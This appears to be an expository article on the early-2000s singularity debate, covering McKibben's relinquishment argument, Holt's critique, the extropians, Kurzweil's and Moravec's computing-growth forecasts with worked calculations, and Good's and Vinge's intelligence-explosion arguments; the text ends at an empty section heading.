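# The technological singularity and the claim that we live at a turning point in history: McKibben, the extropian futurists and their critics

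## What McKibben, the extropians and their critics disagreed about in 2003

The technological singularity is a predicted time when technological change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee, usually because machines have become smarter than people. The mathematician John von Neumann described something similar in the 1950s, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later made the term popular. By the turn of the century, some engineers, roboticists and philosophers, many of them American, expected such a time within a few decades and looked forward to it. In 2003 the environmental writer Bill McKibben took their forecast to a wider public in order to argue against it.

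McKibben's book was *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age*. Kirkus Reviews gave its publication date as 2 April 2003. The book covered germline engineering (changing the genes of an egg, sperm or embryo so that later generations inherit the change), robotics, and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). McKibben wrote that we "just happen to be alive at the brief and interesting moment" when technological growth "spikes".

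Jim Holt, a writer on philosophy and science, criticized that sentence in "My Son, the Robot", a review for Slate in May 2003. In a long passage that the blog Afflictor reprints, Holt complains that McKibben "takes it for granted that we are at an inflection point of history". He adds that the "extropian visionaries" agree with McKibben about this and differ from him only in liking the prospect. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the visionaries Holt named, ran a website that carried a short notice of the review. The notice, The Kurzweil Library's *My Son, the Robot* (2003), lists Holt's complaints against McKibben but leaves out that Holt had made the same complaint against Kurzweil.

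Holt's charge adds a third position to the dispute. Kurzweil and the extropians held that a radical change in human life was coming soon and that people should welcome it. McKibben accepted the forecast, or enough of it to act on. *More Than Enough*, his article in The Ecologist that May, said the promises were worth taking seriously and asked readers whether they wanted the world on offer. He wanted societies to refuse these technologies before anyone had built them, a policy usually called relinquishment. Holt saw no good reason to think the change was coming now.

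Holt used capital letters to mock the futurists' claim that the change was coming now. A reader can agree with him about the decades after 2003 and still think that something of the kind will happen eventually. Afflictor's blogger took roughly that view, thinking that people would not overcome death any time soon but that McKibben and the optimists would probably be proved right in the long run.

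Other reviewers were divided among the three positions. Margaret Atwood, in The New York Review of Books of 12 June 2003, agreed with McKibben about what people should do but doubted that they would do it. Ronald Bailey, in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected to McKibben's call to refuse the technologies, not to his forecast. McKibben had called them the most "anti-choice" technologies anyone had thought of, and Bailey replied that this was "exactly backward". The historian James McWilliams was closer to Holt. In *The End of Genetic Innocence* (The Texas Observer, 1 August 2003), he wrote that sentences like the one about the spike annoy historians, because every generation has thought that it was living at a special moment. Yet his review was friendly, and he granted that McKibben was "hardly crying wolf" about the dangers.

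The dispute took place mainly in books, in reviews and at conferences. McKibben had tried out some of his ideas in *Harper's* in April. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'* placed him alongside Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had published his own warning about runaway technology in *Wired*, and Francis Fukuyama, who wrote *Our Posthuman Future*. The futurists spoke at their own conventions and argued on their own websites and mailing lists. Participants rarely had to define their terms in these settings, and several of the disagreements of 2003 were partly about words.

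### Who the extropians were

"Extropian" was used loosely, but it properly refers to a movement that began with *Extropy*, a magazine started in 1988 by Tom Morrow and Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California. Extropy is the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and More defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists the movement's five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Many members had arranged for a company to freeze their bodies after death in the hope of later repair. They also discussed uploading, which means transferring a mind from its brain to a computer.

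Extropianism was one branch of transhumanism, the wider view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. A reviewer in The New Atlantis, drawing on a book by the transhumanist James Hughes, described a split among transhumanists between libertarians and progressives, and the extropians were mostly on the libertarian side. More's Extropy Institute closed in 2006.

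Holt applied the label to Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the geneticist Lee Silver. There were some grounds for this, since Krieger and colleagues included Moravec's *Mind Children* in their list of ten books that cover the basics of extropian thought, and More counted Moravec, Minsky, Vinge and Kurzweil among his influences. But the four men did not share a doctrine. Silver wrote about engineering embryos, which does not require thinking machines. Minsky had written in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth and that people should think of them as their children. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, expected human and machine intelligence to merge. Moravec, as More summarised him, expected superintelligent machines to follow immediately after machines of human ability and leave humanity behind.

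*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), published in February 2002, is a long exchange about their differences. Kurzweil dated the singularity to about 2045 and expected a machine able to pass for a person in conversation by 2029. More expected the singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He thought organisations and habits change more slowly than machines, and pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before economists could see any effect on productivity.

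They also disagreed about whether anyone could stop the change. Kurzweil wrote that "halting this process is essentially impossible", arguing that two world wars and the Depression had barely slowed the trends. More called the change highly likely but not inevitable, and he listed as one danger a culture that rebelled against it in the name of stability. He was closer to McKibben than to Kurzweil on this point, since both he and McKibben thought a society might reject the technologies, though More feared that outcome and McKibben hoped for it.

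More also worried that people would treat the singularity as a secular Rapture and wait for it to save them. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a younger writer on AI, made a similar complaint about Kurzweil himself on a mailing list in June 2002. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) said that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the event and responded with blank incomprehension to any talk of influencing it. Yudkowsky was a rival, and his account is exaggerated, because in the exchange with More, Kurzweil warned that the technology could go badly wrong and shared More's dislike of passive waiting.

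### Three claims under one word

Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from treating separate claims as one. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these claims into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger version.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and that forecasters can use them to predict when new machines will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as its main advocate.

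The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*. People have produced all technology so far with brains of roughly fixed ability. If technology could produce a better mind, that mind could produce a better one still, and so on. In the strong form of the idea, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process goes far beyond human ability before it reaches a physical limit.

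Vinge contributed the idea of a limit to prediction. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he describes the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. A world with such minds will be stranger than one with better gadgets. In its strong form, the idea is that nobody can say anything about that world. To know where a chess computer will move, you must play as well as it does, and by the same reasoning you cannot foresee what a mind greater than yours will do.

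Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong claim about the limit to prediction, which holds that the world after superhuman AI is unforeseeable. It also contradicts the strong claim about an intelligence explosion, because once machines think at the speed of transistors, progress would no longer follow the pace set by human engineers.

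McKibben based his forecast mainly on accelerating change. Editing a child's genes doesn't require superhuman AI, and neither does most of what he feared from nanotechnology, so evidence about AI, however strong, would confirm only part of his forecast.

In his exchange with Kurzweil, More distinguished three versions of the singularity: a "wall" beyond which nobody can see, a takeover by runaway AI, and a "surge", a fast but continuous passage from the human condition to something else. He expected the surge. Kurzweil agreed that his own models implied at least a surge, and added that whether one gets a surge or a wall depends on a rather subtle difference in mathematical assumptions.

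### Growth curves and the inflection point

*Exponential growth* is growth by a fixed percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time stays constant. In *hyperbolic growth* the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An *S-curve*, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 under each rule. The exponential doubles every 10 years, the hyperbolic curve is 100/(100 − *t*) with *t* in years, and the S-curve starts at almost the same pace as the exponential but has a ceiling of 100.

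| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 60 | 64 | 2.5 | 39.3 |
| 80 | 256 | 5 | 72.1 |
| 90 | 512 | 10 | 83.8 |
| 99 | 955 | 100 | 90.6 |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | 91.2 |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so it becomes infinite at the end of the century, though for most of that time it looks the least dramatic of the three. The exponential never becomes infinite. An observer in year 20 could hardly tell it from the S-curve, since the exponential is at 4 and the S-curve is at 3.9.

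Kurzweil's remark about subtle assumptions concerns how computing power depends on knowledge. Let *W* be the stock of knowledge about building computers, and suppose it grows at a rate equal to the computing power in use. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, then d*W*/d*t* = *W* (leaving out constants) and growth is exponential. If computing power rises with the square of knowledge, then d*W*/d*t* = *W*², and the solution, *W* = 1/(*T* − *t*), becomes infinite at time *T*. Kurzweil had started from the first assumption, but Moravec told him it was too pessimistic because independent inventions multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. Kurzweil did not take the infinity literally, and assumed that the formulas stop holding just short of it.

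Only one of the three curves in the table, the S-curve, has an inflection point, which in mathematics is where a curve changes from bending upward to bending downward. An S-curve grows fastest at this point, so its acceleration ends there. The one in the table reaches it in about year 66, at half its ceiling. It gains 25 units between years 40 and 60, 33 in the next twenty years, and 19 in the twenty after that. Holt and others in 2003 used "inflection point" to mean nearly the opposite, a turning point at which the pace of change was about to shoot up and after which human life would differ fundamentally from all that came before.

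Some extropians had used the idea of an inflection point correctly. Krieger and colleagues expected progress to slow as it neared fundamental limits such as the speed of light, so they inferred that it must be fastest at some time. They called that time the singularity because it happens once in human history. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition about what such a time would be like. But the definition does show that a turning point and an inflection point could coincide, since life might change most deeply just as progress was about to slow.

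McKibben and Kurzweil shared another phrase, the "knee of the curve", for the place where a growth curve seems to turn from flat to steep. McWilliams reported in The Texas Observer that McKibben relied on it heavily, and Kurzweil used it in his exchange with More. An exponential curve has no such place. The exponential column of the table seems to bend around year 40 when plotted up to year 60, and around year 80 when plotted up to year 100. The apparent knee depends on where the chart stops, and a chart of technological progress generally stops at the present, so the knee appears to be near the present.

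### Where the positions part

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, says that advocates of a posthuman future and their critics "are both speculating" about feasibility. That was largely fair in 2003, but the disagreement rests on four questions that evidence or argument can address.

One disagreement is about prior odds, or how likely it is that a given generation lives at the turning point, before anyone looks at the state of technology. McWilliams's remark about every generation is an informal appeal to what philosophers call the Copernican principle, the assumption that our place or time is not special unless evidence shows that it is. The futurists replied, in effect, that they had such evidence.

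Most of that evidence was the record of growth in computing and the economy, which Kurzweil took to show a long acceleration that was still under way. If the record fits an S-curve as well as an exponential, it cannot support his conclusion.

The forecasts can be tested separately against events. Kurzweil attached dates to his predictions, More at least gave a range, and more than twenty years have passed since.

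The remaining question is whether AI speeds its own development, as Good's argument requires. In 2003 there was almost no evidence either way. By July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, was claiming the singularity had arrived.

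## The case from trends in computing: Kurzweil and Moravec

The futurists of 2003 rested their forecast mainly on charts of computing power. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, each collected figures on a century of calculating machines and found that the amount of computing a dollar could buy had grown at an increasing rate. Kurzweil treated this growth as one case of a general law of evolution. Moravec had the narrower aim of estimating when a cheap computer would process as much information as a human brain.

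### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones. He saw technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first steps of life took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. By 2001, he wrote, people were replacing basic technical methods every few years. Critics have questioned his choice of milestones.

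Kurzweil used "paradigm" to mean a basic method of solving a technical problem. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, which levels off as engineers reach the limits of the method. He counted five in computing: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. *We are entering the singularity*, an older essay that he reissued in 2020, gives vacuum tubes as an example. Engineers shrank the tubes until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum, and then transistors took over. On Kurzweil's account, a successor is already growing by the time a paradigm stalls, and the sequence as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

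Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to come next.

People often object that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that colonise a new country. Kurzweil replied that technology makes its own resources, because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. He accepted that physics limits the amount of computation that matter and energy can support, but concluded from his models that nobody would come near that limit in the twenty-first century.

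His reply explains why a new paradigm is possible but not why it should arrive on time. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives a more practical explanation. In the mid-1970s the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, and experienced engineers published many articles explaining why they could not get much smaller. The solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up once companies needed them and paid to develop them. By 1996 newspapers were printing similar warnings about details of 0.1 micrometres, and Moravec expected the same outcome. The sceptics' objection to the S-curve argument starts from the fact that commercial pressure works only if some laboratory has a successor ready, and that four paradigm shifts in one industry are a small basis for a law.

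Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, across 49 machines from the twentieth century. On the chart's logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line, but the points curved upward. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online summary with a chart of 150 computers, Moravec similarly reported that the doubling time had fallen from two years to one in three decades.

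### Why the growth rate itself would grow

To explain the upward curve, Kurzweil began with a model in which computing power is proportional to *W*, the stock of knowledge about building computers, and d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, where *k* is a constant. This gives only ordinary exponential growth, which is a straight line on his chart, so the model could not explain the curve without an addition.

He added money. Let *N* be total spending on computing, and suppose it grows exponentially, so that *N* = eʳᵗ. Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing that people do, which is spending multiplied by power per dollar:

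d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*

Dividing both sides by *W* shows that knowledge grows at the rate *kN*. Since *N* is growing exponentially, the growth rate is too. If spending doubles every 30 years, for example, the doubling time of computing power halves every 30 years. Starting from *W* = 1, the solution is

*W* = exp[(*k*/*r*)(eʳᵗ − 1)]

This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but unlike hyperbolic growth, it never reaches infinity at a finite date.

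Kurzweil made a slip when he solved the equation. The solution he printed simplifies to a constant raised to a power proportional to *t*², in which the growth rate rises along a straight line and not exponentially. The slip does little harm, because his equation does lead to the double exponential he claimed, and so does the curve he fitted to the data. If *C* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and *u* is the number of centuries since 1900, the fitted curve is

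log₁₀ *C* = 6 × 3.4ᵘ − 11

The table gives some values, with the doubling time that the curve implies for each year.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The curve and the equation do not fit together well. On the curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. In the equation, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computing should have risen only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. It must have risen far more, since the business began with a few tabulating machines and, by Moravec's account, had become, together with communications, the largest industry on earth. Most of the extra money must therefore have gone into problems that were getting harder to solve. Kurzweil's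 equations have no term for that difficulty, and his forecast depends on whether spending keeps growing faster than the difficulty does.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) repeated one of his best-known claims, from his 2001 essay. He wrote that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, about a thousand times as much as the twentieth. The claim follows from the single assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

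Take the rate in 2000 as 1. By the end of the first decade it is 2, by the end of the second it is 4, and by 2100 it is 1,024. If each decade counts at its closing rate, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Kurzweil seems to have counted this way, because the same method reproduces his other figures. It gives the twentieth century about 20 years of progress, the number in the 2005 book (in 2001 he had put it at 25). It also matches his claim that the next hundred years' worth of progress would take 25 calendar years, with 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 in the next five years.

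Counting each decade at its closing rate overstates the total, because the rate reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(*t*/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years. A hundred years' worth of progress then takes 30 calendar years, not 25. Counting each decade at its opening rate would give a total of 10,230 years. All three methods give a ratio of 1,024 between the two centuries, but this only restates the assumption of ten doublings.

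The larger difficulty is what "a year of progress" measures, because Kurzweil's own curve for computing gives very different answers depending on the unit. If the unit is the computing power per dollar that engineers added in 2000, the curve implies something like 10⁴⁹ years of progress by 2100; if it is the number of doublings they achieved that year, the curve gives about 200 years. Kurzweil used a measure of the first kind when he remarked that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day.

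Kurzweil said that the "paradigm-shift rate", the speed at which people replace one fundamental method with another, doubles every decade. To measure this rate, someone would need a list of such changes and a rule for comparing their size. The rule would have to settle, for example, how much bigger or smaller a change the World Wide Web, one of Kurzweil's examples, was than electric light. He gave no such rule, so his figure of 20,000 restates his assumption and is not evidence for it.

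In one passage of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil did put the claim in a form that can be tested against the historical record of economic growth. He wrote that the economy's underlying growth rate would also double about every decade. Starting from 3.5 per cent a year, which he described as the speed limit that policymakers then considered safe, the rate would reach 14 per cent by 2020 after two doublings and nearly 3,600 per cent by 2100 after ten.

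### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's dates begin with an estimate of the brain's computing power. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second in each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He then found the year when his curve crossed that level, and his fitted formula does produce the four dates he gave. He expected $1,000 to buy the equivalent of one human brain around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. For the whole human race, which he took as 10 billion brains, his dates were 2049 for $1,000 and 2059 for one cent.

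He did not think errors in his estimate of the brain's power mattered much. Because the curve was so steep, he calculated that the date would slip by only about nine years if the brain were a thousand times more powerful than he thought, and by about 24 years if it were a billion times more powerful.

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a machine will be able to pass the Turing test by passing for a person in a text conversation. This takes suitable software as well as fast hardware. In a Big Think interview, *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said that by 2029 scientists would have finished reverse-engineering the human brain, meaning they would understand how it functions well enough to copy its methods. His date therefore depends on a second trend, in brain scanning and modelling, which his equations do not cover.

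The derivation of 2045 is less clear. Kurzweil said that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. This figure makes most sense as a calculation about spending. Once $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains together, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. On the 2001 curve, the price of that much computing falls to $1,000 around 2049, slightly later than his date.

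In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, questioned the choice of a billion as the threshold. It pointed out that no particular event seems to depend on that level, and asked why the changes Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption. It suggested that the figure might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. In that case, 2045 is the latest plausible date on Kurzweil's assumptions, and there is no special reason to expect the change in that year.

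### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec's 1998 paper appeared in the first issue of the Journal of Transhumanism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) announced it to the extropians' mailing list that March in *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper*. Whereas Kurzweil had counted the brain's connections, Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue that does a job computers could already do, so that he could measure how much computing the job takes.

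He chose the retina, the thin layer of tissue at the back of the eye. It belongs to the brain, but scientists can study it easily and understand it fairly well. It detects edges and movement and sends the results along the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Moravec's calculation went as follows:

- Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, so one complete image takes a million detections.
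- The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
- Robot-vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's work must run a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS.

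The arithmetic is correct, and the result is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The weak step is the last one, in which Moravec assumed that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. By his own count, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. Kurzweil's estimate, based on counting connections, is 200 times higher than Moravec's if one calculation is taken as one instruction. The highest of the three estimates is therefore 20,000 times the lowest, though computing power that doubled every year would grow by that factor in only about fourteen years.

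Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two evenly matched, as they nearly were. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and if his brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

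Moravec found that memory also supported his comparison between brains and computers. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS of its estimated processing speed, the same ratio that computer designers had settled on over decades.

To get a date, Moravec estimated when this much computing power would cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS, but nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any person can do. He concluded that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s.

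That date allowed for some slowdown in the growth of computing power. By his account, AI researchers in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to work with, and reaching 100 million would take between 17 and 18 doublings. At the yearly doubling he reported for the late 1990s, they would have got there around 2016. Doubling every 18 months would move the date to 2024, and doubling every two years to 2033. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), compared several estimates of the brain's computing power and argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

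Moravec expected machines to match human abilities at different times, not all as soon as the hardware was cheap. He pictured those abilities as a landscape and computer performance as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and memorising facts are the lowlands, which were covered long ago. Chess and theorem-proving are the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the high peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks in about another half century.

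In his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec divided this period into four generations of general-purpose robots, about ten years apart. He compared the robots of 2010 to lizards, those of 2020 to mice, those of 2030 to monkeys and those of 2040 to people. The first generation would follow fixed programs, the second would learn from experience, the third would rehearse an action in a mental model of the world before trying it, and the fourth would reason.

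### Is a computer as fast as a brain a mind?

The main objection to both men is that computing power alone would not give a machine the abilities of a brain. Kurzweil partly accepted this. He wrote in 2001 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and in the essay he reissued in 2020 he acknowledged that without the right software a computer would be only a very fast calculator. A contributor to Serendip Studio, an educational website, raised the objection against Moravec in particular. The contributor had little doubt that artificial networks could in principle do everything a brain does, but thought it would be harder to find out exactly what the brain does and then write a program to do it.

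Moravec replied that weak computers had held AI back. Researchers had worked on intelligent machines for decades with little to show for it, which looked like proof that the software was the hard part. But while computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the level of an insect, because funding fell as fast as prices. Researchers used machines that cost $10 million in the mid-1960s and workstations that cost $10,000 by the late 1980s.

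After 1990 the computing power available to artificial intelligence programs began to double every year, and Moravec thought this was why their results improved. Programs that read printed text had relied on hand-written rules at 10 MIPS (million instructions per second), but at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Chess programs had always had more computing power than most, because computer companies liked the publicity and lent chess programmers their best machines. They went from beginner to world champion in forty years with what Moravec called a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves they could examine.

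This is good evidence that weak hardware had held AI back, but weaker evidence that strong hardware would be enough, since chess has exact rules and a clear winner, which most human activities lack.

Both men also argued that nobody would need to write a mind line by line. The human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so much of the brain must consist of repeated structures that learning shapes. Kurzweil estimated that the initial design, without its repetitions, would fit into about 100 million bytes, the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Moravec expected companies to train programs on large computers and copy the results into millions of cheaper machines, much as AI companies do now. The genome argument does show that the starting design is compact, but such a design can still be very hard to discover. Kurzweil himself thought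 that learning multiplies the brain's complexity by more than ten million.

Kurzweil's preferred way to get the software was to copy the brain. Scientists would scan it in ever finer detail, eventually from the inside with robots the size of blood cells, which he expected by about 2030. They would then model it one region at a time. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had written a working simulation of part of the human hearing system. He also described an experiment in San Diego in which researchers wired artificial neurons into a network of lobster neurons and found that the mixed network behaved like a natural one. These results were real but covered only small parts of nervous systems, and Kurzweil relied on exponential growth to make the rest possible.

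If the copying took longer than developing the hardware, cheap computing power would accumulate unused. A writer for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, considered this case in *early retirement how soon*. If programmers found the missing idea only after the hardware was plentiful, the change could be sudden instead of gradual.

Some critics object instead that even a machine that behaved exactly like a person would have no real mind. Moravec answered that we judge minds by what they do. Kasparov said he sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, while the engineers who built it saw only fast searching and a library of openings. Moravec sided with Kasparov. He wrote that a brain under a microscope does not look intelligent either, and he expected the engineers who know a robot's workings best to be the last to admit that it has a mind.

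Kurzweil was more cautious on this point. He held that no objective test can show whether anything is conscious, and predicted only that people would come to accept the machines' claims to be conscious. He called this a political prediction, not a philosophical argument. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that tiny structures in neurons perform quantum computing, which would make the brain much harder to copy. Kurzweil replied that there was no evidence for this and that, if true, it would delay copying the brain by a decade or two.

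The dispute over consciousness matters greatly to anyone who hopes to live on as a computer program, but much less to the forecast of a singularity, because a machine that can do a scientist's work will speed up science whether or not it feels anything.

### What Kurzweil kept and changed in 2024

Kurzweil kept the law of accelerating returns in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He still expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045.

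In 2001 Kurzweil's account of the software relied mainly on scanning brains. In the 2024 introduction he pointed instead to large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which AI companies had trained on huge amounts of text. He also expected people in the 2030s to connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud.

Kurzweil also moved the date at which the curve turns steep. In 2001 he wrote that productivity growth was just entering its explosive phase, and in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the knee of the curve. In 2024 he placed the start of the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. The apparent knee of any exponential chart moves along with the present in this way.

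The most important change concerns the double exponential. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his chart curved upward on a logarithmic scale, but in 2024 he described the line as roughly straight, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. He had reported a doubling time of one year in 2001, and his fitted curve implied about eleven months by 2023. He wrote in 2024 that a dollar now bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, while the 2001 curve predicted about 220,000 times as much.

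On these figures, computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially, as Kurzweil predicted, but the growth rate has stopped rising. That weakens his claim that errors in estimating the brain's computing power hardly matter. If the doubling time is fixed at sixteen months, a thousandfold underestimate means a delay of about 13 years instead of nine, and a billionfold underestimate means about 40 years instead of 24.

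Kurzweil kept the 2045 date but predicted a smaller gain in intelligence. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* reported his earlier prediction that people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In the 2024 book, he expected them to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by the same year.

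## The case from machines that improve themselves: Good, Vinge and the extropians

Some futurists relied on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which does not depend on charts of past progress. The argument would still apply even if computing had advanced slowly or unevenly until someone built the first machine that could improve on itself.

### Good's argument of 1965

Good set out the argument while he was working at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His reasoning runs as follows:

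1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore surpass every person at designing machines.
3. So it could design machines better than itself.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the last step: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

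The second step follows from the definition, but the third does not quite follow from the second, because a machine could be better than any person at design and still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, who later rebuilt the argument, filled this gap by supposing that people had designed the first such machine. If it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than anything they can, and so better than itself. But Good compared the machine with a single person, and large teams design computers. A machine cleverer than any engineer might still get less done than the industry that built it, unless its owners could afford to run many copies.

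The fourth step assumes more than the earlier ones. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not say how large each improvement would be. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, the later machines never become much more intelligent than the first.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nothing in his five steps supports that date. He also believed that designers would first have to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both, and the explosion could not start until they did. He devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons represent meaning and memory.

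### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University as well as writing science fiction. In a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways in which this could happen:

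- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

The fourth route overlaps with the germline engineering that McKibben feared. Vinge thought the number of routes was a reason for confidence, though he noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. A stall in hardware would therefore hold back all three.

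Vinge used the term *intelligence amplification* for the use of networks and interfaces to extend human minds. He thought this would probably be easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, the same trend that Kurzweil and Moravec relied on, but his reasons for expecting sudden change were different.

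Vinge based these reasons on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it. People can test an idea in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind able to run such mental experiments much faster still would leave the human past as far behind as humans had left the other animals. He also saw no reason why these minds would not create still more intelligent ones, even faster.

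### Why Vinge thought prediction would fail

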